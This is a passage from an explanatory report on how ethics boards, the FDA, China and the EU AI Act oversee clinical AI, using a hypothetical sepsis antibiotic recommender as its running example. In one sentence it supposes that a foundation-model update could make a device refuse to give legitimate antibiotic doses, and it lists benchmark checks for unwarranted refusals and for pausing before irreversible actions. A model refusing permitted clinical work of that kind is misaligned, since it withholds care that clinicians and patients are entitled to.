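The 2021 software is now old, and later trials have tested other systems. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) reports a live comparison of human and machine plans at the same hospital for 61 children and adults with brain tumours. Most patients had two human plans and one machine plan. Machine plans made up 34.5% of the options and 36.1% of the oncologists' choices, so the doctors showed no clear preference. They judged 54 of 58 machine plans and 103 of 110 human plans acceptable. The machine plans took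 about 46 minutes less to make and gave slightly less radiation to normal brain tissue, but the researchers could not tell whether the lower dose helped patients. When asked to identify the machine's plan, the oncologists were right about half the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. Blinding of this kind may therefore be imperfect, although the difference was not statistically significant.

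The largest recent study is ARCHERY, which involved more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. ecancer's *AI tool for radiotherapy can support the global effort* (2026) reports that the software planned treatment to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases. This is encouraging for countries with few specialists, since the software takes little more than an hour to do work that can otherwise take weeks. But the trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *ARCHERY*, lists the study as observational, and the reported results cover the quality of the plans but not whether patients treated with them live longer or have fewer side effects.

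A panel of infection specialists might endorse version B's advice on a thousand old charts. That would be a good reason to begin a trial, but the board could not predict from it what a tired doctor would do with the advice at four in the morning. The board should therefore require the panel's endorsement before live testing but not accept it as a substitute.

### Conditions for a live trial

Once the software can affect patients, the board has to find out who will stop a bad recommendation. The MRCT Center advises the board to check that the study plan names the people who will review outputs before they influence care, and sets criteria for when they should intervene. It also recommends training staff in the system's limits and guarding against over-reliance. For version B, the plan should specify which doctor reviews the output, what the doctor must check in the chart, and what happens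 if nobody is free within a few minutes, rather than just saying that "a clinician will review the output."

The board should also want stopping rules like those in a drug trial. The MRCT Center suggests setting thresholds in advance for recognising that an algorithm has changed, and having a way to return to an earlier version if performance falls. A trial of version B could add clinical limits, such as pausing if the drugs chosen by the software were ineffective against the microbe more often than those chosen by doctors in the comparison group, or after any serious reaction to a drug that the patient's chart ruled out. Someone on duty at night must be able to switch the system off without first reaching the company.

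Changes to the model are a particular problem for AI trials. If the model is adaptive, meaning that it continues to learn from new data, the researchers and the board should agree beforehand which changes require another review. Even a supposedly locked product can change if it depends on a language model that another company hosts and updates. Patients who enrolled in March might then receive advice from different software than those who enrolled in June, and the trial's average result would describe neither version. Huang gives an example of suitable wording, in which the researchers lock the model version, weights and prompt template before they begin the analysis.

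One of the references on evidence standards in these guides is out of date. The MRCT Center and the University of Washington both cite the FDA's guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which the agency withdrew in January 2026. NIH still lists the guidance on a web page it has edited since the September 2026 executive order. Researchers still need to show that a system works, but boards can no longer cite the guidance as current FDA policy.

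Washington expects the consent form to explain what the AI does in the study, whether it is static or adaptive, and whether a person will review its output before it influences a decision. The form should describe known risks, such as incorrect predictions and bias, and the safeguards against them. It must also cover the participant's data, including any commercial use and what the researchers will keep if the participant withdraws. Removing someone's records from a database doesn't remove what a trained model has learned from them, so Huang advises researchers not to promise to retrain the model unless they can.

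An honest consent form for version B would say that a program will propose the antibiotic, that the doctor can reject the proposal, and that nobody yet knows whether patients do better with the program. It should also mention that doctors sometimes accept wrong advice from software. "Your doctor remains in charge" would be true, but it could lead a patient to trust the doctor's check too much.

Many people with severe sepsis are confused or unconscious, so a consent form is little use to them. A relative or other legal representative can consent, but the hospital shouldn't delay antibiotics to find one. US rules allow some emergency research without prior consent, under strict conditions that include consulting the community beforehand. Existing treatments must also be unproven or unsatisfactory, which would be hard to argue for standard antibiotics. The company might do better to let doctors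 give the first dose as usual and use the software for the next decision, when there has been time to ask for consent. The trial would then provide less evidence about the first hour, when the choice of treatment matters most.

### How systems escape review

These protections apply only if a board sees the study, and there are several lawful ways to avoid one.

A hospital can classify its use of the software as quality improvement. If it randomly assigns half its sepsis patients to version B to publish the results, it is doing research and needs a board's approval. If it switches on an authorized version for everyone and compares this year's deaths with last year's for its own purposes, it probably isn't doing research, although it exposes more patients to the software and learns less from them. Quality-improvement rules exist for a good reason, since few people would want a hospital to convene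 a board before changing a handwashing poster, but that reason doesn't apply to choosing a drug for a critically ill patient.

Labelling a study "quality improvement" doesn't always remove oversight, as Tsang and colleagues' brain-tumour study shows. Their hospital's research ethics board and its quality-improvement committee approved the work as quality improvement and waived consent from patients and families. Oncologists then chose machine-generated plans for 22 of the 61 patients. The waiver is defensible because an oncologist selected each plan and specialists checked it before treatment. Still, some parents would presumably have liked to know that software had helped design their child's radiotherapy.

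The US health department's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) has proposed a stricter approach to validation work. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the committee accepts that testing an algorithm is not research if the developers will apply it only to the original dataset. If they intend to use it on other people, the committee compares the work to developing a diagnostic test and recommends the same degree of oversight. Its advice is not official policy.

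Studies can also avoid ethics review by using data without identifying details. The Common Rule generally doesn't treat people as human subjects if researchers use only de-identified records about them, and it exempts some research on identifiable records too. SACHRP points out that patients had to supply much of this information to get care, and that combining datasets can reveal who they are. It concludes that much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting people. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady note in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that some trials of AI systems also avoid review because they use de-identified data.

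Washington has responded by interpreting "human subject" more widely. Its ethics office now requires review of some AI studies that use de-identified data, to reduce the risk that someone will re-identify the patients. This closes part of the gap at one university, and expedited review should keep the burden modest. But the change mainly addresses privacy. A board could be satisfied that nobody can trace the records and still overlook that they came from a hospital whose unusual patients would make the resulting treatment advice unreliable elsewhere.

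Private research can fall outside the federal rules. techinhsr explains that the United States requires ethics review only for federally funded research and most FDA-regulated research, though sponsors and journals may also require it. Suppose the maker of the discharge tool pays for a trial at a private clinic that receives no federal research money. If the tool is not a medical device, federal law might not require a board to approve the trial, even though the software influences which drugs patients take. However, many universities apply the federal rules to all their research, and a few states, including Maryland, extend them to private studies.

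Finally, a board can review a study without understanding the software. In *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023) observe that boards often lack expertise in AI. They tried extra questions for applicants at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and report that the questions sped up review and made risks easier to assess. This does not necessarily mean that reviewers caught more of the dangerous studies, and the researchers left quality-improvement projects for later work.

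Even with expertise, US boards would still have to follow the rule that they disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. SACHRP points out that the rule is lopsided, because boards may count the benefits society could gain from the new knowledge. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that some scholars doubt whether ethics boards are the right bodies to oversee such trials, and suggest that investigators assess the risks to society themselves.

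### Second review in China

China's rules cover more private work and provide for a second opinion on some high-risk systems. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which took effect that December. The measures apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. An organisation that does ethically sensitive work in medicine or AI must set up a committee of at least seven people, including experts in ethics and law and members from outside the organisation.

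For activities on an official list, the organisation needs the committee's approval and must also ask a local or sectoral authority to arrange a review by at least five experts from outside the committee. The list includes developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health. The committee must then check on the work at least every six months. In August 2025 the industry ministry proposed separate measures for AI that also provide for expert review.

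A second panel could make up for a hospital committee that knows little about software or is reluctant to refuse a powerful colleague. But it is not fully independent, because the authority that convenes it may also want to promote the local AI industry. The measures also let an organisation skip the second review if another government approval process already covers the activity and makes ethical compliance a condition, which could be the case for some medical devices.

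China also exempts some research on anonymised data, under separate 2023 measures for medical research. But the exemption applies only if the work harms nobody and involves neither sensitive personal information nor commercial interests, so a company building a product from hospital records would have trouble using it.

Version C of the sepsis system, which places orders itself, would probably be on the list for a second review. Version B probably would not, because a doctor makes the decision, even if the doctors in the trial later accepted nearly all of its proposals.

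## United States review before sale

An ethics board can let a company test version B of the sepsis system on patients, but only the FDA can let the company sell it. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple items such as bandages, and most Class I devices need no review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most medical AI. A device belongs in Class III if the rules for the lower classes would not make it safe enough and it sustains life, is very important for preventing harm to health, or could cause unreasonable injury.

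### Three routes to market

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already lawfully on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | Laboratory and software tests, with clinical data in a minority of cases |
| De Novo classification | Nothing similar exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | Often a clinical study, commonly of accuracy |
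| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | The device's own evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | Usually clinical trials, along with a review of manufacturing |

The FDA "clears" a device through the 510(k) route, "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a device only through premarket approval. So a company that calls its AI product "FDA approved" is usually wrong.

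A 510(k) submission compares a new product with an older one, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the maker shows with data that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA reviewers can require a clinical study but usually don't.

Software can reach the market this way without anyone testing its effect on patients. The FDA cleared the insulin app UpDoc, for example, by comparing it with an older product, the d-Nav System. The older product's maker may have used the same route, and the chain of comparisons can go back to devices on sale before 1976, when Congress introduced systematic review. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court observed that the process focuses on equivalence, not safety. In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises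 the US government, recommended replacing the process.

Small losses can also add up along the chain. Suppose the first dosing program picks a suitable dose 90% of the time, and reviewers allow each successor to do so two percentage points less often than its predicate. The fifth successor could then be right only 80% of the time.

Requiring a trial for every new product would be wasteful. If an app uses the same dosing formula as an older one, a trial would mostly test the formula again. This argument is weaker when the new part of the product is what could hurt someone. In UpDoc, that part is the conversation, since a patient might misreport a glucose reading to a language model or misunderstand its reply. The company studied whether people could use the app without dangerous mistakes, which addresses that risk more directly than the comparison with an older product does.

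The De Novo route is for devices with no suitable predicate. The FDA creates a new category and can attach special controls, such as required clinical testing, which later products of the same type must also meet. Competitors can then use the 510(k) route and cite the first product as a predicate. In 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, software from Prenosis that estimates whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours.

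Version B could not use the ImmunoScore as its predicate, because choosing a drug is a different intended use from estimating a risk. Unless the company found a closer predicate, it would probably make a De Novo request. If the FDA decided that no special controls could make the product safe enough, version B would need premarket approval. Once version B was on sale, the maker of version C could not simply cite it as a predicate, because removing the doctor's approval raises a different safety question.

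According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, an FDA pilot called TEMPO lets participating companies sell products without prior authorization while they collect data on real-world use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

### Studies of devices the FDA has authorized

Researchers have tried to judge the system by counting how many authorized AI devices had clinical evidence. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for published validation of 521 devices and found none for 226 (43%) and randomized trials for only 22. That count is now out of date, as the FDA has since authorized many more devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) later covered 903 devices. The FDA's public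 summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and explicitly said there was none for 218 (24%). Only 12 of the reported studies were randomized.

The two teams used different definitions, so comparing their figures can't show whether practice improved. The figures may also understate the evidence the FDA saw, because makers can submit studies that never appear in a public summary. But a device could count as validated based on its accuracy on stored scans. Most authorized AI devices are for radiology, where researchers can often compare the output with a known diagnosis. That kind of study, like shadow testing, would provide less information about a treatment system such as version B.

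*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025), a short paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

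The last finding fits the view that clearance without clinical testing lets faulty products through, but doesn't prove it. Recalls were also concentrated among publicly traded companies, which may have more users to notice a fault and more staff to report it. The share of early recalls is also inflated, because most AI devices are recent and many had not been on sale long enough to have a late one.

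Recall counts are a poor measure of harm. Many recalls are software corrections that let customers keep using the product, and a company that recalls quickly may be more careful than one that doesn't. The counts also can't be turned into rates, because nobody knows how many patients each device affected. Most importantly for treatment software, a recall requires someone to notice a defect. If version B chose a slightly worse antibiotic for one patient in fifty, doctors would see a few more patients recover slowly and would probably attribute this to the sepsis. The 890 devices without a recall include some that work well, some that hardly anyone uses, and perhaps some with faults that nobody has found.

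### Predetermined change control plans

All this evidence concerns a device as it was when the FDA authorized it. Makers of AI often want to retrain their software later, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness ordinarily needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review some changes before the maker makes them. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, before Congress wrote the idea into law. The procedure runs as follows:

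1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make.
2. For each change it writes a protocol, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests it will run and what score the new version must reach.
3. It assesses the risks of each change, and of several changes together, and explains how the tests would catch a problem.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the device and authorizes both, or asks the maker to narrow the plan.
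5. When the maker carries out a listed change, it follows the protocol. A version that misses the required score stays unreleased.
6. If the new version passes, the maker releases it without a new submission, records the results and tells users what has changed.

The plan for version B could cover retraining each year on recent laboratory results, since bacteria become resistant to drugs over time. The inputs, the drugs it can choose from and the type of patient would stay the same. The protocol might require the new version to choose a drug that works against the patient's microbe at least as often as the old version did, both overall and among patients with kidney disease.

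The plan could not cover a change that lets the software place orders itself. That change would turn version B into version C, which has a different intended use, so the maker would have to return to the FDA.

Even an allowed change can harm patients if the score used to test it is poorly chosen. A retrained version B could pass the test above by recommending the broadest antibiotic for nearly everyone, because such drugs work against more microbes. Patients would then face more side effects, and resistance would spread faster. A sensible plan would also limit how often the software could recommend those drugs.

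### When the underlying model changes

A change control plan assumes that the maker decides when its software changes. Suppose version B relies on a foundation model (a general-purpose AI system) that another company runs on its own servers. That company could update the model to make it better at writing code, and the hospital's antibiotic advice might be different the next day.

A change to the foundation model can cause problems in a device even if the model knows as much as before. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's August discussion paper, notes that foundation models influence when a device refuses a request and how it formats its output. If the model's developer tightened its policy on dangerous substances, the model might start refusing to give doses for an antibiotic that can damage the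 kidneys at high doses. If the model started writing numbers differently, the device maker's software might misread a dose.

Hall Render also says that change control plans suit this situation poorly, because a maker has to describe its changes in advance and can't describe an update that another company hasn't designed yet. The FDA's quality rules call for new checks after release when a maker changes the design, but Lenz points out that performance can drift even when the maker has changed nothing.

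The FDA has not chosen a solution. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes options under consideration, from recording a change in the maker's own quality files to getting the FDA's authorization before making it. Requiring authorization would protect patients more, but a model developer with millions of other customers is unlikely to hold back an update while the FDA reviews a sepsis product.

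Device makers can partly protect themselves by contract if they pay for a fixed version of the model, require notice of updates and secure a right to audit. They still need a way to detect unannounced changes. In 2024, the consultancy Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough. Such a test should quickly reveal a broad change, but rare errors are harder to catch. If an update introduced an error affecting one patient in a thousand, a random set of 500 test cases would contain no example of it about 61% of the time. Repeating the same 500 cases every night wouldn't help, so the maker would need to rotate cases and add extra ones for dangerous situations, such as severe allergies.

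The FDA has also suggested a voluntary "master file" for foundation models. The developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. A device maker could then, with permission, refer to the file without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar arrangement for gel capsules, whose manufacturer can give its recipe to the FDA without revealing it to the drug company.

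A file would help reviewers during authorization, but it would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product. It is unclear why a large developer would take part. The FDA concedes in the paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and medical devices are probably a small part of their business.

For a product like version B, the safest arrangement may be for the maker to run its own copy of a model that the developer has released for others to use, so that no outside company could alter it. The maker would give up automatic improvements and might have to settle for a less capable model, but it could test any replacement before a patient's treatment depended on it.

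### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA raised these questions in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change what makers must do today. Commentators disagree about whether the agency could adopt the ideas under its existing powers. Lenz thinks the proposals for review before sale would fit existing processes, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

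Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told the news site STAT that he eventually expects both broad guidance and narrower documents on particular topics, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington warns that formal policy could take years.

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it has not, although more than 1,500 authorized devices contain some form of AI. Innolitics, however, counts UpDoc as a cleared device with a language-model function. The spokesperson and Innolitics may only be counting different things, since UpDoc's language model doesn't set the dose.

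The first axis of the FDA's risk grid measures how independently a function acts. Version B is "action-directing" because a doctor carries out its instruction. Version C places the order itself. "Fully autonomous" seems the more accurate label for version C if the order goes through while the doctor is with another patient, though its maker might argue that a doctor supervises it because someone can cancel the order. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders among the examples of fully autonomous functions.

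Both versions belong near the top of the second axis, the severity of a wrong output. Version C is therefore in the highest-risk corner, while version B is as high on severity but operates less independently. Covington notes that the FDA does not link positions on the grid to classes I to III or say how much evidence each position would require. The company could therefore plot both products correctly and still not know whether it needed a trial.

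**Benchmarking.** Evaluation would begin with standardized tests that involve no patient care. The FDA argues that it can't test generative AI on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, as it usually would, because the range of both may be too large, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency would instead test abilities, using the finished device and not the foundation model alone.

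Innolitics lists ten elements. For version B, examiners might check whether the software adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, gives the same answer when they reword a case, and performs equally well for different groups of patients. They would also check whether it shows false confidence when the evidence is disputed and whether it refuses requests it should answer. For version C, they would also check whether it pauses for a person before taking an irreversible step. The examiners could include another language model, provided it was independent of the maker and the model developer.

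A high benchmark score could reflect memorization, because the questions in a public test may have been part of the model's training data. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA, in an earlier request for comments, noted that static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real-world conditions.

**Clinical confirmation.** The maker would then collect evidence from real or realistic care, using one or more of five methods:

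- running the device on past patients' records
- shadow testing on live cases
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge the device's output on real cases
- a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Version B should need one, because the other methods can't show what happens to patients when doctors act on its advice.

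The FDA must also decide how well a device has to perform. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency may compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician", and may judge either the software alone or the doctor and software together. The software's own performance matters for version C, and the team's performance matters for version B. A team can do worse than its better member if the doctor overrules good advice and accepts bad advice. The median is also a debatable standard, since a hospital with excellent infection specialists could install a device that meets it and end up treating patients less well.

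### The comparison with training doctors

The FDA compares benchmarks to the exams doctors take in training, clinical confirmation to supervised practice, and monitoring after sale to periodic reassessment.

An examination works for people partly because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can explain how kidney disease changes a drug dose can almost certainly also tell a kilogram from a pound. A language model can explain the dose change very well and still occasionally make an absurd mistake with the units, so a good score on a sample of tasks is weaker evidence of how it will do on other tasks. A model's error can also harm more patients than a badly trained doctor would, because every copy of version B would make the same error in every hospital that used it.

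These differences are reasons to make the tests harder and more varied, not to abandon the idea. Testing abilities is still better than relying on a fixed list of inputs, which can't cover an open-ended system. Lenz objects that the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, so the new names could cause confusion. She also notes that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers should write the design requirements from which they would derive a passing score.

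### Competing comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The disagreement predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after a 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes.

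**Physicians and other providers.** *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This is persuasive for faults in the model, because the company is much better placed than a doctor to discover, for example, that the software errs in 3% of patients with liver disease.

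The best argument for giving doctors and hospitals some responsibility is that some failures happen where the maker can't see them. A hospital may connect the software to the wrong field in its records, or use it on a ward it was never tested for. Doctors and hospitals with no responsibility would also have less reason to look for such problems. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, suggests a division of work that seems right. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

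The American Medical Association also wants doctors to keep control, on the grounds that software can't replace a physician's judgment. In June 2026 its delegates adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, the AMA announced. Applied strictly, the policy would rule out version C no matter how well it performed in trials, and it is hard to reconcile with automated insulin pumps. It also conflicts somewhat with the demand about accountability, because doctors who insist on making the final decision can't easily disclaim responsibility for it.

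The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the framework's two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, companies will describe similar products differently and reviewers will have no common standard. It also fears that abrupt boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around a category instead of reducing the risk. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict because clear criteria create boundaries. The FDA could reduce this conflict by increasing the required evidence gradually across the grid, though the law would still sort the products into three classes.

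The Chamber also doesn't want the FDA to presume that software is riskier when patients use it, because some of it only prepares them for an appointment. The FDA is concerned that patients may be less able than clinicians to recognize a wrong answer. That is a good reason to start from a higher estimate of risk, which a maker could lower by showing that a qualified person checks the output before anyone acts on it.

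The federation also wants the severity axis to account for any human reviewer. For version B, this would count the doctor twice, because leaving the action to a person already counts in the product's favor on the other axis. It would also assume that the doctor catches errors, which the maker should prove.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. It would rather have the FDA test particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The FDA already proposes to choose its tests according to intended use, so the practical disagreement may be small.

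Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. A patient can get the same bad advice from a general chatbot as from a medical app, so a rule that depends on marketing misses much of the danger. But the FDA's authority over devices depends on intended use. If every program that can answer a medical question were a device, the agency would have to review search engines and word processors with AI features, leaving it less time for products that choose treatments.

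The proposal with the largest practical consequences is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale examines one version on one population, costs money before the manufacturer has revenue, and can't predict every failure. Monitoring covers the patients who use the device and continues after each update. The firm has a commercial interest in the change, but its argument is sound, though incomplete.

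Owens also welcomes the attention to monitoring, because she thinks current standards are too loose. But better monitoring need not come with weaker evidence at the start. A fault can harm patients before anyone detects it, and monitoring is a poor way to tell whether a treatment recommendation helps. If deaths from sepsis fell after hospitals installed version B, the cause could be the software, a milder winter or a new nurse on the night shift. A randomized trial can separate these explanations, and is much easier to run before the product becomes part of ordinary care.

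Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the trade in any case. The agency has suggested in earlier guidance that data collected after sale could fill some gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to rely on them. Relying on such data for generative AI would suit software whose errors are quick to spot and easy to reverse, but Version B's errors are slow to spot and hard to reverse.

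## European human-oversight duties and rules in other countries

European law addresses version B's errors partly by regulating the doctor's check. The EU's AI Act requires the maker to design high-risk software so that a person can oversee it, and the hospital to assign that job to someone competent. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They should start on 2 August 2028, unless the EU first moves them into device law or drops some of them.

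### Rule 11 and notified bodies

Whether the AI Act's strictest duties cover a medical product depends on its class under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The classes run from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11, as Lexaris reproduces it, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that drives another device generally takes that device's class, according to Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency.

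Rule 11 has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that shows a doctor the basis for its recommendations. The discharge tool would therefore need outside review in Europe, although it would probably be exempt from FDA review.

It is debatable whether version B belongs in class IIb or class III. A wrong antibiotic can kill a patient with sepsis, so the wording of Rule 11 suggests class III. But EU guidance on the rule, which adapts the international grid, puts software that drives care for a critical condition in class IIb and reserves class III for software that treats or diagnoses. Makers of class III devices must normally run a clinical investigation, while makers of class IIb devices can more often rely on other clinical evidence.

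For classes IIa and above, the maker hires a notified body, a private certifier that a member state has designated. MedTech Dive reports that there were 51 in October 2025. The certifier audits the maker's quality system and examines technical files, including the risk analysis, software tests, clinical evaluation and instructions for use. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. For version B, the certifier should ask how the maker will learn of bad recommendations after sale.

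Notified bodies audit companies repeatedly, so they learn more about them than a single review would show. However, they compete for manufacturers' fees and, like the FDA, don't observe hospital wards. The European Commission has proposed lighter supervision. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the plan would replace the fixed five-year certificate cycle with continuing risk-based reviews, cut routine audits to one every two years and routinely allow remote audits.

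### When a medical device is high-risk

A medical AI product is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a medical device itself or a safety component of one, and device law must require a third party to assess the device. Version B meets both. Class I software that the maker certifies itself meets only the first. (Emergency triage software is on a separate list of high-risk uses, so it can qualify by another path.)

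In July 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, limit the term to AI whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts. The change could help a company that puts a scheduling feature in an infusion pump, but it does not affect version B, which is the whole product rather than a component.

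A change to Rule 11 could matter more. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that the Commission wants to put some software into lower classes, and that products in a low enough class would no longer need a notified body. Those products would then no longer meet the second condition for being high-risk under the AI Act, so the change could remove both the outside review and the oversight duties. The discharge tool might be reclassified this way, but Version B is too dangerous to be an obvious candidate.

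Hospitals that write their own software may already be able to avoid both. Device law lets a hospital make a device for its own use without involving a notified body if, among other conditions, no suitable equivalent is on the market. On a literal reading, a version B built in-house would then not be high-risk either.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The first three paragraphs of Article 14 set out the general human-oversight duty for high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the user to carry out, or do both.

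The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do:

- **(a) Understand and monitor.** The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly. For version B, this would include knowing that the company never tested it on pregnant patients, if that were so.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act describes this as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output. It singles out systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which describes version B exactly.
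- **(c) Interpret the output.** A doctor who sees "80%" beside a drug has to know whether it means the chance that the drug works against the microbe or the model's confidence in its own choice.
- **(d) Refuse or override.** The overseer must be free to leave the system unused in any situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A doctor can cancel an order, but nobody can take back a dose that has already entered the patient's blood.
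- **(e) Intervene or stop.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but the article does not require anyone to sign off on medical decisions. Version C could therefore comply without a doctor approving any order, as long as someone could understand what it was doing and stop it in time. Its maker would still have to comply with EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect people.

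Clause (b) only requires the maker to help doctors remain aware of automation bias, and the maker could argue that a training slide and a line of on-screen text do this. But a doctor who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong dose, and experiments on clinicians give little reason to think that a warning is enough.

### A test for version B

An assessor could check most of this by watching doctors use the product. Suppose the assessor recruits 20 doctors like those who would use version B, including junior staff who cover nights, and gives each of them 30 simulated sepsis cases with realistic interruptions. In three of each doctor's cases, the assessor replaces the software's recommendation with a harmful one, for a total of 60 planted errors. A second group of doctors treats the same cases without the software.

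| Clause | What the assessor does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand | Includes a type of patient the maker excluded from testing | Doctors use the advice as if the patient were typical |
| (b) Automation bias | Compares the two groups on the cases with planted errors | Doctors with the software choose harmful drugs much more often |
| (c) Interpret | Asks doctors to explain the scores and missing-data warnings | They give the wrong meaning |
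| (d) Override | Times how long it takes to accept a recommendation and to replace it | Replacing it takes far longer or needs a senior colleague's permission |
| (e) Stop | Switches the software off in the middle of a case | Old advice stays on the screen, or nobody knows who must choose the drug |

The last row is about more than having a button to switch the system off. If version B had chosen the first antibiotic on a ward for two years, the junior doctors there might have little practice at choosing one themselves. Switching it off would then be safe only if someone else could take over within minutes.

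Suppose the doctors catch 45 of the 60 errors. The Act doesn't specify whether 75% is enough. The assessor also couldn't be sure of that figure, because this result from a sample of 60 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 63% to 84%. The range would be wider if some doctors were much better than others.

The assessor should also count the good advice that doctors wrongly reject. If the software is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, doctors correct a fraction *c* of those errors, and they replace good advice with a bad choice in a fraction *f* of the remaining cases, then the share of patients who get a bad drug is:

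*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the software recommends a bad drug for 5% of patients and doctors correct 75% of those errors, 1.25% of patients still get a bad drug. If doctors also replace 2% of the good recommendations with bad ones, the total rises to about 3.2%, which is still better than the software alone. If they replace 4%, the total is about 5.1%, slightly worse than the software alone. A sensible pass mark would therefore apply to the total error rate and compare it with that of doctors working unaided.

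Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no measurable standard for human oversight. It requires the provider to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not specify how much time an overseer needs, how many patients one person can watch, or whether anyone must look at every recommendation. This is reasonable because the article also covers exam-marking software and AI used in lifts, and no single number would suit them all.

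Technical standards could supply the missing detail, at least by specifying a method of measurement. They are late, and the European Union cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until they are available, two notified bodies could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same product.

### The hospital's duties

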